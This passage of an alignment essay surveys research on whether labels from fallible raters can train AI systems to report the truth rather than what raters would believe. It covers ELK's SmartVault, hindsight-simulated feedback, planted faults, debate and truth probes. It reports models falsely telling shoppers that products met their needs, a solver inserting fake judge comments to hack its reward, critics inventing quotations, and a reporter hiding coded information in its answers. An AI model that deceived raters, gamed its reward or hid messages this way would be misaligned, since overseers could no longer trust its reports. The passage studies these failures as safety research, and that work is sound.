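Policy advice illustrates why the lower rows of the table are so hard to fill. After a government raises the minimum wage, statisticians can count the jobs, and that count is rater-independent. But judging the policy also requires knowing how many jobs there would have been without the rise, which nobody can count. Researchers can estimate that number by comparing similar districts, and the estimate is sometimes good, but it comes years after a rater had to label the advice. Even a perfect estimate would not settle how many lost jobs a given rise in pay is worth.

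Strategic advice is usually harder to judge, because there is often no second case to compare. If a company follows a model's advice to enter a new market and makes money, its directors still don't know what the company would have earned by staying out, or whether the advice was good or just lucky.

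## Whether better labels can separate the concepts

Labels can single out the reality concept only if some of them are correct on divergent cases, which are the cases that raters get wrong. A developer could get correct labels on some of these cases by asking someone better placed to know, waiting for the consequences, planting faults herself or giving her raters an AI critic. But the new source of labels will have its own limits, so a more sophisticated appearance concept may fit the enlarged training set.

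### Asking the person who did it

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues looked for a training set that would separate correct answers from answers that look correct to a human. They considered three proposals, each meant to fix the one before.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first considers having a trusted person operate the SmartVault, an imaginary building where an AI guards a diamond. The operator tries to fool the people watching, then supplies the label. Say the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9 to fake the picture while she removes the diamond. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator's label of "stolen" counts against a system that predicts the observer's answer and in favour of a direct translator.

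This works only for tricks the operator intended. A programmer who left out the century rule on purpose can correctly label his calendar program "broken", but one who has never heard of the rule will label it "working", just as the reviewer did.

A more thorough human simulator, which works out what an observer would conclude after checking for all 100 weaknesses, also fits the operator's labels. Doing this perfectly would take too much computing, so Christiano and colleagues suppose that the simulator reasons as well as it can. It then fails to notice a trick only if the AI's predictor has failed to notice it too, and in that case the direct translator is also wrong. The labels therefore give the direct translator no advantage. The two systems still differ on attacks that no person would think of, such as one that corrupts the computer's memory through physical principles that people don't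 understand.

### Teaching people what the AI knows

The second proposal is to extend human understanding with AI assistants, which could help people form hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that developers can train such assistants to be honest and as useful as possible. An operator with this help could carry out and label attacks that no unaided person would understand, and a system that simulates an unaided person would get those labels wrong.

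The obstacle is that people may need more computing than the predictor did to reach the same knowledge. The predictor learned by gradient descent, while people extend their knowledge by making changes they understand. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could easily take much more computing to train. They want a method that adds only a little to the computing needed to train the AI, and within that limit people may never learn everything the AI knows. The labels would then also fit "what people would conclude with all the help possible within that limit".

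Their third proposal, *imitative generalisation*, uses search to close this gap. Developers train a model to estimate what people would predict if they changed their picture of the world in a given way. They then search for the change that leads to the best predictions, and people adopt it. If the search is as efficient as the training that produced the predictor, people should end up with a model of the world as good as the predictor's, and they can use it to label cases.

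This could fail because of *ontology mismatch*. An ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world. People want the new model to add facts about transistors while leaving "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the model that predicts best may contain nothing that corresponds to either word. People who adopted it could predict every frame of the video and still have no way to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

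A model that describes only atoms is the easiest example to picture, though Christiano and colleagues doubt the real problem will look like that. Another model might predict events from laws about ideas and societies without representing any individual person's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about models whose internal workings don't resemble any description a human would give, and they suspect that parts of today's language models are already like this.

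Christiano and colleagues offer some hope with a thought experiment in which aliens hand us the code that runs our universe, along with a program that turns it into video. Discovering that code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding the parts that correspond to familiar objects might take only a few years, and the right match could be obvious once we found it. But they could not describe a procedure for recognising the right match in every case. If developers label some examples and search for a match that fits them, they may find a human simulator again. So Christiano and colleagues turned from richer labels to changing what training favours.

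### Waiting for the consequences

Collecting labels later can reveal what an inspection missed. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a robber hides a theft behind a fake screen, which later rips. A label collected before the rip will probably be wrong, but one collected afterwards will be correct. Waiting can also correct for persuasion, since a customer who believed a salesman may change her mind when the parcel arrives.

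Waiting for real consequences can be slow, expensive or dangerous, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them. In ordinary training on human feedback, a rater who judges advice has to predict where it will lead, and the advice itself can make her too optimistic. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a model first works out what she would probably do and what would happen next, and she sees this outcome before she rates the advice.

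Their main experiment used a shopping chatbot that could see the prices and eight features of three products, but the customer could not. She had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask questions before buying a product or leaving without one. Her true utility was −1 if she bought something that didn't meet the requirement and 0 if she bought nothing. If she bought something suitable, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. The training data contained 10,000 pairwise comparisons of conversations.

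| Ratings used to train the chatbot | Customer satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Given straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Given after an outcome simulated by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Given after an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to claim falsely that products met the customer's requirement, while those trained on ratings given in hindsight more often admitted that none did.

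Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people, who first rated the conversation and then, if they had bought something, learned whether it met their requirement. The immediate ratings averaged 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the honest chatbot, which was trained with hindsight, so a developer with only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. After buyers learned the outcome, the averages were 2.65 for the first chatbot and 3.71 for the second. True utility was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64 per cent for the first and 23 per cent for the second.

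The results with the smaller simulator show that the simulation need not be very accurate. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator can work without seeing what the chatbot said, so the chatbot's statements cannot make the forecast too optimistic.

But a mistake that the simulator makes regularly may still raise the chatbot's ratings. If the simulator treated every expensive television as having 8K resolution, the chatbot would earn good ratings by recommending expensive televisions. Training on such outcomes favours "the simulated outcome looks good" over "the outcome is good". This is probably a minor problem in a shop where eight features describe each product, and a much bigger one for advice on economic policy.

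Raters can also miss errors in hindsight. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot wrongly told a customer that no television had 8K resolution, she could have left without buying one and never discovered the mistake.

Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error that comes from watching for too short a time. They count each later reward a little less, multiplying by a factor γ for every step. If a rater sees N steps of consequences, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots is off by at most

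γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total value cannot exceed 10. The error is at most about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. Longer observation therefore helps if what the rater observes is accurate. If the fake screen in the vault never rips, the rater will see a safe diamond at every step. And if an AI can learn that raters always check after a month, training rewards plans that fail in the second month as highly as plans that never fail.

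### Planting faults on purpose

A developer who breaks a program herself knows the right label without relying on an inspection. She could take 1,000 apparently sound calendar programs, delete the century rule from half of them and label those "broken". The reviewer would pass all 500 broken programs, so these labels count heavily against the concept "what the reviewer would judge".

*Tampered ML* (2026) applies this idea to research. The researchers add a realistic flaw to an experiment from a published paper, then test whether AI models can detect the flaw. To check the labels, human reviewers compare the original and altered designs and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it is fair and consequential. Confirming a flaw someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it, so reviewers can support labels they could not have produced themselves.

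The choice of faults in the labelled examples affects which concepts the labels rule out. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), some faulty scientific reports contained numbers that did not match the results file or the run log. In others, the report, results file and log all contained the same wrong number. An automatic check that traced each number to its source caught all 49 inconsistent reports but none of the 25 consistent fabrications. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. A system trained only on the first group of faults could learn "the numbers agree" instead of "the result is right", and would then pass all the consistent fabrications.

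Labels on the unaltered items are less reliable. Suppose 25 of the 500 programs that the developer left alone contain faults nobody has noticed. She labels them "working", so the reality concept fits only 975 of the 1,000 labels, while the concept "somebody planted a fault here" fits them all. This problem arose in practice for Dong, who read the AI auditor's complaints about supposedly clean reports and data and found that some pointed to real defects.

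Success on planted faults may also not carry over to natural ones. On scientific data with planted faults, an automatic validator and the AI auditor together flagged 112 of 140 faulty items (80 per cent) and 2.9 per cent of clean ones. Dong also tested the auditor on 110 programs in which a language model had made mistakes by accident, all of which had passed the visible tests. Eight readings by the auditor caught only 30 per cent of these and flagged 16 per cent of correct programs. The materials were very different, so this is not a fair comparison of planted and natural faults. Some of the "mistakes" may also not have been mistakes. Of the 57 that Dong's first three sets of auditors never flagged, two AI raters judged that 44 concerned behaviour that the task description had left open.

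Even perfect labels on planted faults do not rule out one appearance concept, which is whether a program contains a kind of fault that somebody thought to plant.

### Critics and debaters

An AI critic can turn a divergent case into one that the rater gets right, for instance by reminding the calendar reviewer of the century rule. In *debate*, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or weaker model decides between them. The hope is that a false claim will be harder to defend against an opponent with an incentive to expose it. Labels collected this way still fit the concept "what the judge would conclude after hearing both sides", so their usefulness depends largely on how often that conclusion is true.

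*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) reports the strongest evidence so far that a critic can help during training. One model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, which stayed fixed throughout, judged eight times whether each final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. In the main comparison, the researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress.

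Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that looked as if the judge had written them. About 90 per cent of its solutions did this by 30 per cent of the way through training. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and remained stable as training continued. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a similar pattern on ten programming questions, where selecting solutions to please a judge lowered accuracy until the researchers added a critic.

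The critic could fool the judge too. In early experiments, it won almost every time by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues set a limit of 150 words. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. A reply from the solver helped restore the judge's performance. The researchers think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge without such restrictions, and note that less certain subjects may be harder than mathematics.

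A critic also has to know something the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The share of wrong answers the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and these mistaken approvals do the most harm in training. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Where a critic helped, a single critique gave almost all the benefit. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

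People can benefit from debate as well. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but a conversation with a single AI that argued for one answer did not help (51.3 to 48.8 per cent). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, although the fall could be due to chance.

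Even after the debates, people were wrong in about 42 per cent of cases. If their remaining errors follow a pattern, a system trained on their verdicts can learn the pattern.

An experiment by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, suggests that rhetorical techniques can sway human judges. The researchers generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, logical fallacies, unnecessary length or early claims designed to stick in the judge's mind. Among 369 people, these changes shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique. The researchers also kept only speeches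 that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary debates may be less affected. But training a debater to win would also push it to find whatever sways the judge.

Using several judges may help. In Carro and colleagues' study, groups of people with votes weighted by confidence improved from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Voudouris explains in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that juries help when their members make different mistakes, but can make shared mistakes worse. If three people each have a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of one another, the majority is wrong about 22 per cent of the time. On a question that misleads 70 per cent of people, the majority is wrong about 78 per cent of the time. A debater who learns which questions mislead most people can therefore mislead a jury more often than a single judge.

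### Do the labels have to cover everything?

Every source of labels misses some cases where appearance and reality differ, but a system that gets those cases wrong may still be good enough if they are rare or harmless. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on a condition of this kind. It describes an AI that does alignment research inside a company, where a small number of mistakes would be acceptable and developers could keep training on new cases as they arose. If the AI writes a faulty calendar program, for example, somebody can correct it and add it to the training data. The argument fails for the vault, where a single theft loses everything. The missed cases must also stay rare after developers select the outputs that raters approve, because this selection can make convincing failures common.

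The optimist's second argument does not require the remaining cases to be harmless. Each new source of correct labels rules out simpler appearance concepts. Once the labels draw on operators, fault-planters, critics and later events, an appearance concept that fits them must account for what each of these would reveal. The reality concept, whether the diamond is there, stays the same, and a capable predictor may already represent it. Training could therefore settle on the reality concept long before the labels cover every case where the two concepts differ, much as a network can learn to add from a tiny fraction of the possible sums.

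Some experiments fit this hope. Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot only on shopping conversations, but its average score on a set of tests for invented facts rose from 0.44 to 0.50. Training on immediate ratings lowered the score to 0.43. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a model that outperformed its human labellers at telling which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60 per cent of the time, while a method that used no human labels reached 80 per cent, as high as training on correct labels. The same method failed when the goal was to prefer poems that mentioned the sun, because the model would not naturally pick out that preference.

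Developers may also be able to use unreliable labels if they know how unreliable each one is. In a small experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a model judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer varied, and each training prompt described how easily the evaluator was swayed. When the researchers then asked for answers that would satisfy a strict evaluator, the model accepted an average of 22 per cent of wrong sums, compared with 48 per cent after ordinary training. The model learned to use the descriptions in six of nine training runs. It had also seen cases during training in which honesty received a higher reward than agreement.

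Other evidence is less encouraging. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on a language model's internal state, using correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers was larger. They then used it to choose between right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. The classifier did worse when they added a distraction, such as a character who agreed with one of the solutions at random. They also tested methods that use no labels, and most of these sorted political statements by political leaning when the task was to tell true ones from false ones. Neither approach was reliable, and combining them only partly helped. The results show that training on correct labels for easy cases can fail to generalise. They don't show how often this happens, because Canavan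 and colleagues chose the distractions to make the task hard and ran most of the experiments on a fairly small model.

Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that training on easy questions would produce honest answers to hard ones, but they rejected the method because they could describe a case where it failed. They set such a strict standard because a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find another. They also answer the optimist's second argument. A single appearance concept, "what the best-informed people would conclude", could fit the labels from every source, so an appearance concept need not be a patchwork with a separate piece for each source.

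Better experiments could help decide between these views. Researchers could train a system on correct labels from several sources but leave out an entire kind of divergent case for which they know the right answers, such as a type of fault that nobody planted. If systems answered those cases correctly in run after run, even when far more capable than their raters, the optimist's view would be much stronger. If they did well on the kinds of case they had trained on but repeated the raters' mistakes on the rest, Christiano and colleagues' fear would look realistic. It would also help to know whether more capable models keep internal variables for ordinary things like diamonds, or whether these become harder to find. But every such experiment needs some way to establish the right answer, so none can include an attack that leaves no sign anyone could recognise.

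## Which concept training favours when labels do not decide

When the labels fit both concepts equally well, something else in training determines which one a system learns. The Astral Codex Ten post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* attributes the choice to "inscrutable AI reasons" or a coin flip. The technical name for those reasons is *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes training more likely to produce one solution than another that fits the data equally well. It can come from the network's structure, the way gradient descent searches, or what the network learned before it was trained on raters' labels. If developers had good evidence that inductive bias favoured the reality concept, Friedl and colleagues' theorem about raters who make no mistakes would not apply to them.

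### The case for the reality concept

As Christiano and colleagues argued about the SmartVault, a system that predicts events well probably represents much of what is happening. If it represents the calendar program's missing century rule, an honest reporter only has to find that information and pass it on. A reporter that simulates the reviewer also has to work out how she will read and test the code. If training favours the solution with fewer parts, it may well favour the honest reporter.

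There is some evidence for such a preference. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites studies in which gradient descent fitted simple functions before complex ones. It suggests that a pretrained model with strong relevant concepts might correct its raters' errors, because the intended rule is a simpler fit than the raters' misreading of it. It also cites a weak-to-strong experiment in which Burns and colleagues trained a strong student on unlabelled material related to the task before showing it any of its weak supervisor's labels. The student then recovered more of the right answers, perhaps because the extra training made the right concept easier to find.

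Pretraining is another reason for optimism. Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text, much of which distinguishes being right from seeming right. An accident report may describe a cracked bridge that an inspector passed. To predict how the report continues, a model has to distinguish the bridge's condition from the inspector's opinion of it. Detective stories, retractions and bug reports require similar distinctions. A model may therefore have separate concepts of "works" and "passed review" before any rater labels a program, and training on labels would only have to select one of them.

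Pretraining does seem to give a language model some distinction between true and false statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, as it read true and false statements about animals. The probes perfectly separated true from false statements they had not seen before. When the researchers replaced the model's learned weights with random ones, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, so the probes could not have built the distinction by themselves.

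### What children learn from other people

Children seem to be a counterexample to the worry about labels. A child learns the word "true" largely from other people, who call things true when they believe them. Almost everything she hears would fit equally well if the word meant "what grown-ups believe". Yet she comes to understand that grown-ups can be wrong about what is true, so perhaps a machine could too.

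But a child also acts and sees what happens. If her father tells her there are biscuits in the tin and she opens it and finds none, she has a divergent case with the correct label, which she got by looking in the tin. A language model in pretraining cannot check claims this way. It reads what people wrote about what they found, and those people chose what to mention and were sometimes mistaken.

The reply is weaker for models that learn by running programs or submitting proofs to a checker, since their mistakes do have consequences. But a consequence can correct a belief only if it occurs, so neither a child nor a model will learn that a diamond is glass if nobody ever tests it.

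Children learn to apply "true" to claims they have no way to check, such as what a dead king had for breakfast. So something in how people learn extends the concept beyond the evidence. It could be an inductive bias that gradient descent shares, or it could be specific to human brains. Children show that a learner can acquire a concept of truth from fallible testimony and some experience, but not that a neural network will.

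### The case for the appearance concept

Pretraining teaches an AI about people as well as about reality, because most text records what somebody thought. An accident report that mentions a crack, for example, also explains how the inspector missed it. A model of human judgement is therefore at least as likely to be available as a model of the facts. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano points out that an AI whose work already involves predicting people can reuse that machinery to match the labels. To answer honestly, it may have to build new machinery for putting its own thoughts into words.

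He quantified this argument in another 2021 post, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. In the post's example, a model is given video from the last few days and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. Suppose the model can predict that someone will blackmail her. An honest system would mention the blackmail, but one that predicts human answers would leave it out if the people who wrote the training answers would have missed it.

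A system that predicts human answers and one that answers honestly both need the same picture of the world, which Christiano supposes takes a trillion bits to describe. That picture already includes the people who produce the training data, so predicting their answers takes only a pointer to the right place in it, perhaps 1,000 bits. Answering honestly takes rules for translating the model's internal variables into ordinary language, perhaps 10,000 bits. If every extra bit halves the chance that training finds a solution, training is 2^9,000 times as likely to find the human predictor as the honest system.

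These figures are illustrative, and the comparison depends heavily on what the system has already learned. A vault predictor trained on video can work without English, so a reporter would have to learn from scratch which of the predictor's variables correspond to "diamond". A language model has had to connect words with events to predict text, so it may already contain most of the 10,000 bits. In that case, both concepts would take few extra bits to specify, and the gap between them could be small or even reversed. Krestnikov's experiments with longer and shorter false rules also showed that bit counts do not determine what real networks learn.

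The argument is stronger for systems whose model of the world is very unlike ours. Simulating the rater doesn't become more complex as the system becomes more capable, but translating the system's concepts into ours may. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters for complexity or for the computing they use, and found that both penalties run into the same problem. If the predictor is complicated enough, locating the diamond in it can take more bits and more computing than simulating a person who looks at a screen.

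Nor does the simulated person have to be careless. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a further post in the series, describes an idealised human who reasons perfectly from what she observes:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is a question, ω is what she observed, s is a possible state of the world as she conceives it, and O(s) is what she would observe in that state. She works out how probable each state is, given her observations, and answers accordingly. If ω is a video of a diamond on a pedestal, she will answer "safe" whenever honest videos are much more common than faked ones. The formula does not include the AI's knowledge of the theft.

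### Making honesty pay for itself

Christiano proposed a way to remove the human predictor's advantage in simplicity. In his view, honest answers are at a disadvantage because the system describes language twice, once in its translation rules and again in its model of people, who also use language. If the system learned the meaning of language first, it could use that knowledge to describe people more briefly.

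The proposed model has two outputs, called "heads", that share one picture of the world. One head predicts the answer a person would give, and the other gives the true answer. Training first settles both heads and part of the picture, leaving out all the facts about how people answer questions. It then fills in those facts under the condition that the two heads agree on a set of questions that people answer correctly. Most imaginable populations would use words differently and fail this condition. If only one in 2^10,000 would pass, the condition shortens the description of people by 10,000 bits.

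With N standing for the trillion bits of the full picture, the totals are:

| System | Bits |
|---|---|
| Predicts human answers | N + 1,000 |
| Answers honestly | N + 10,000 |
| Both heads, without the agreement condition | N + 11,000 |
| Both heads, with the agreement condition | N + 1,000 |

The two-headed model now needs no more bits than the human predictor. Christiano thought the method could do no better than this tie, so he added a second step to break it. A more careful labelling process, which uses extra camera footage, several people and help from AI, finds some cases that ordinary labellers get wrong. These labels rule out a head that predicts the ordinary labellers. A head that predicts the careful process still fits, but Christiano supposes that this process is harder to describe and takes 2,000 bits instead of 1,000. The model that fits everything with the fewest bits then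 has an honest head, and it needs 1,000 fewer bits than the model that predicts the careful process.

He called the assumptions behind this calculation "somewhat-heroic". One of them is that the careful process is harder to describe than the ordinary one. In the post on the naive strategy, he tried to deal with predictable errors in the labels and the ease of reusing a model of people. He wrote that he didn't think he had succeeded, but he was fairly optimistic that some approach could deal with both problems. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of later work with Christiano, identifies many problems with the proposal and patches some of them.

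### Regularisers and their counterexamples

A *regulariser* is an extra term in the training objective that rewards or penalises something other than fit to the labels. If the two reporters fit the labels equally well but differ in some measurable way, a regulariser could make training favour the honest one. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the SmartVault report, offered prizes for ideas of this sort. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes to those that overcame all the counterexamples known at the time. It then looked for new counterexamples.

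One winning idea was to require that the reporter's answers change smoothly. Imagine ten attempts to steal the diamond. In each, the robber raises a screen that shows a picture of the untouched room. He takes one second to raise it the first time and halves the time on each later attempt. On the tenth attempt, for the first time, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so a viewer cannot notice it. The direct translator answers "stolen" all ten times. The human simulator answers "stolen" nine times and then switches to "safe", although almost nothing in the room has changed between the last two attempts. A penalty for large changes in the answer between similar situations would therefore count against the human simulator.

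"Similar" is hard to define. The obvious measure is how close the predictor's internal states are, but the predictor might describe the world with something like a list of sentences. Adding "not" to one sentence would barely change the list but would greatly change the world it describes. The direct translator would then have to change its answer abruptly, so the penalty could be larger for it than for the human simulator. The Center looked for a better definition of continuity and did not find one.

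A more popular proposal was to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI. Developers could train the second AI to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter when the reconstruction was accurate. The human simulator gives the same answers about a real diamond and a glass one that look alike on video, so its answers contain less information about that state.

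A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by hiding a code in its answers. It might write "the diamond is safe" or "the diamond is secure", for example, depending on some fact about the predictor unrelated to safety. Developers could block this by allowing only "yes" and "no" and checking the answers for consistency, but the reporter could then hide its code in details that the video leaves open. If a viewer cannot tell whether anyone has tampered with the camera, several complete stories fit what she sees, and the reporter can convey information to the second model by choosing among them. The story would be false but consistent, and the code might convey more than the truth would. The Center considered it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could do this efficiently, so it gave the proposals prizes.

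A third proposal resembles a view that the Center considers common among optimistic researchers, that a system made honest early will stay honest because each small update is easier than a switch to dishonesty. Developers would train a series of slightly more capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalise the difference between each reporter and the next. When the predictor is simple, direct translation may be the easiest way for the reporter to answer. The proposal could fail when a predictor begins to use a new way of representing the world alongside the old one. The reporter then needs an entirely new translation for the new part, even if the predictor barely relies on it at first, and simulating a human for that part may be easier. The resulting system could be honest about some things and not about others, depending on how it happens to represent them.

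These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Nobody knows how often a network's internal states behave like lists of sentences, so someone building real systems might still prefer a smoothness penalty to none.

### Models that learned two sets of answers

Experiments can test whether a model keeps a variable that tracks the truth while it outputs something else. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models for this purpose by fine-tuning eight open language models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a systematic mistake if it contained the name Bob. For example, in prompts with Bob's name, a sum counts as correct only if its first digit is one too high, and the largest city in a region counts as its capital.

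The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' internal states, using only prompts with Alice's name, and applied them to prompts with Bob's. A probe that had found what the model was about to answer would agree with Bob, while one that had found the truth would still give the correct answer. They used the same kind of score as the tampering benchmark, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. As Burns and colleagues did for their students, they measured how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling each probe recovered. The floor is the score of a probe trained to match Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best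 method scored 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75 per cent. A detector of unusual internal activity, which had seen only easy questions with Alice's name, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95.

The labelling problem arose on a small scale with the probes, because the correct answer and the model's answer were the same in Alice's prompts and the labels fitted both. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as the best probe at any layer. This rule needs no labels from Bob's questions.

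Two of their methods searched for a direction in the network's internal states without using labels, by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They still needed a few labels to tell which end of the direction meant "true". These methods were less accurate, recovering 54 per cent in the harder test, but they rarely tracked the model's output. When the researchers trained them on all the prompts, including Bob's hard ones, recovery fell to 15 per cent for one and 36 per cent for the other. Mallen and colleagues concluded that the methods' advantage was an inductive bias towards a variable that stays the same whoever is speaking, rather than the ability to use unlabelled data.

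These results are encouraging, but the models were trained in an unusual way. Each one learned from two sets of labels, and a name in the prompt indicated which set applied. One set was correct, so training on it rewarded the model for working out the correct answer. A system trained on a single rater's labels gets no such separate training on correct answers. In the arithmetic tasks, even Bob's answers required working out the correct one, because a model has to find the real sum before it can add one to the first digit, whereas a reviewer who has never heard of the century rule doesn't start from the right answer and then alter it.

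Mallen and colleagues describe a further gap between their experiment and real systems. Their models answered truthfully for Alice and used a different method for Bob, and the probes learned only from the truthful answers. A real system might use a single method throughout, such as predicting the rater's answer, that differs from the truth only on cases nobody can label. Developers would then have only examples from the untruthful method to train a probe on.

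### Truth or accepted belief?

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be tracking something else that correlates with truth. Bao and colleagues, whose probes worked so well on statements about animals, think the probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts, because language models learn largely by imitating human text. On the statements researchers use to train probes, such as those about which country a city is in, accepted beliefs and facts nearly always agree.

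Their main results suggest that models differ a great deal in how well they represent even this overlap. They trained probes on positive statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did no better than chance on any of six topics for Llama 2 7B, but beat chance on all six for the largest model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. If the trend continues, more capable models will have more consistent concepts of truth, or of what people accept as true.

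History provides many cases where accepted belief was false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had language models play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical characters from past eras. For each character, they compared false statements that he or she would have believed, such as that a substance called the aether transmits light, with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. On the scale they used, 0 is the average probe score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones. They also challenged each model on false claims it had made and tested whether it reasoned from them. Their results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

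| Training | Rise in probe score of false claims | Claims the model defended | Answers that reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 example answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer training on the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern beliefs from the character's era. The third concerns a model that became broadly harmful after training on bad medical advice, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Its probe score is for claims that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the other two figures cover a wider range of false claims.

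A model briefly trained to play Darwin spoke like him, but its probe score for his false beliefs hardly moved. This is evidence against the idea that truth probes simply track what the current speaker would say. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate probe to tell the false claims a character would have believed from those he would have rejected. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's (a cosine of −0.003), so the two probes were detecting different things.

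But the probe could be tracking either truth or today's accepted belief. Every statement that Sturgeon and colleagues classed as false is one that modern readers know to be false, so both explanations predict a low score. The scores were also not very low. After the short training, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, compared with 0.86 for statements that were true then and are true now. The training had added only 0.05, so most of that score was there before it. The probe may partly be measuring how plausible a statement sounds or how often people have written it, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. A cleaner test would use a model trained only on text from before, say, 1880. If its truth probe gave a low score to the claim that the aether exists, the probe would be tracking more than the beliefs of the period.

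The other two rows of the table raise a different concern, that the concept of truth a model acquires in pretraining may not survive later training. Longer training on a character increased the rate at which Llama denied modern truths by 37.5 percentage points. In the harmful model, the direction that best separated true from false differed substantially from the original one (a cosine of 0.58). A developer who relies on pretraining to supply the reality concept therefore has to check that her own training has left it intact.

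Sums offer another way to separate truth from accepted belief, because people have no opinion on most sums until they work them out. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple equations such as 37 + 15 = 52 and applied them to statements about which country a city is in. At a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored 0.96, and close to 1 when the model was prompted to judge correctness. A probe that tracked only familiar beliefs would be unlikely to transfer so well, so this is some evidence for a more general variable.

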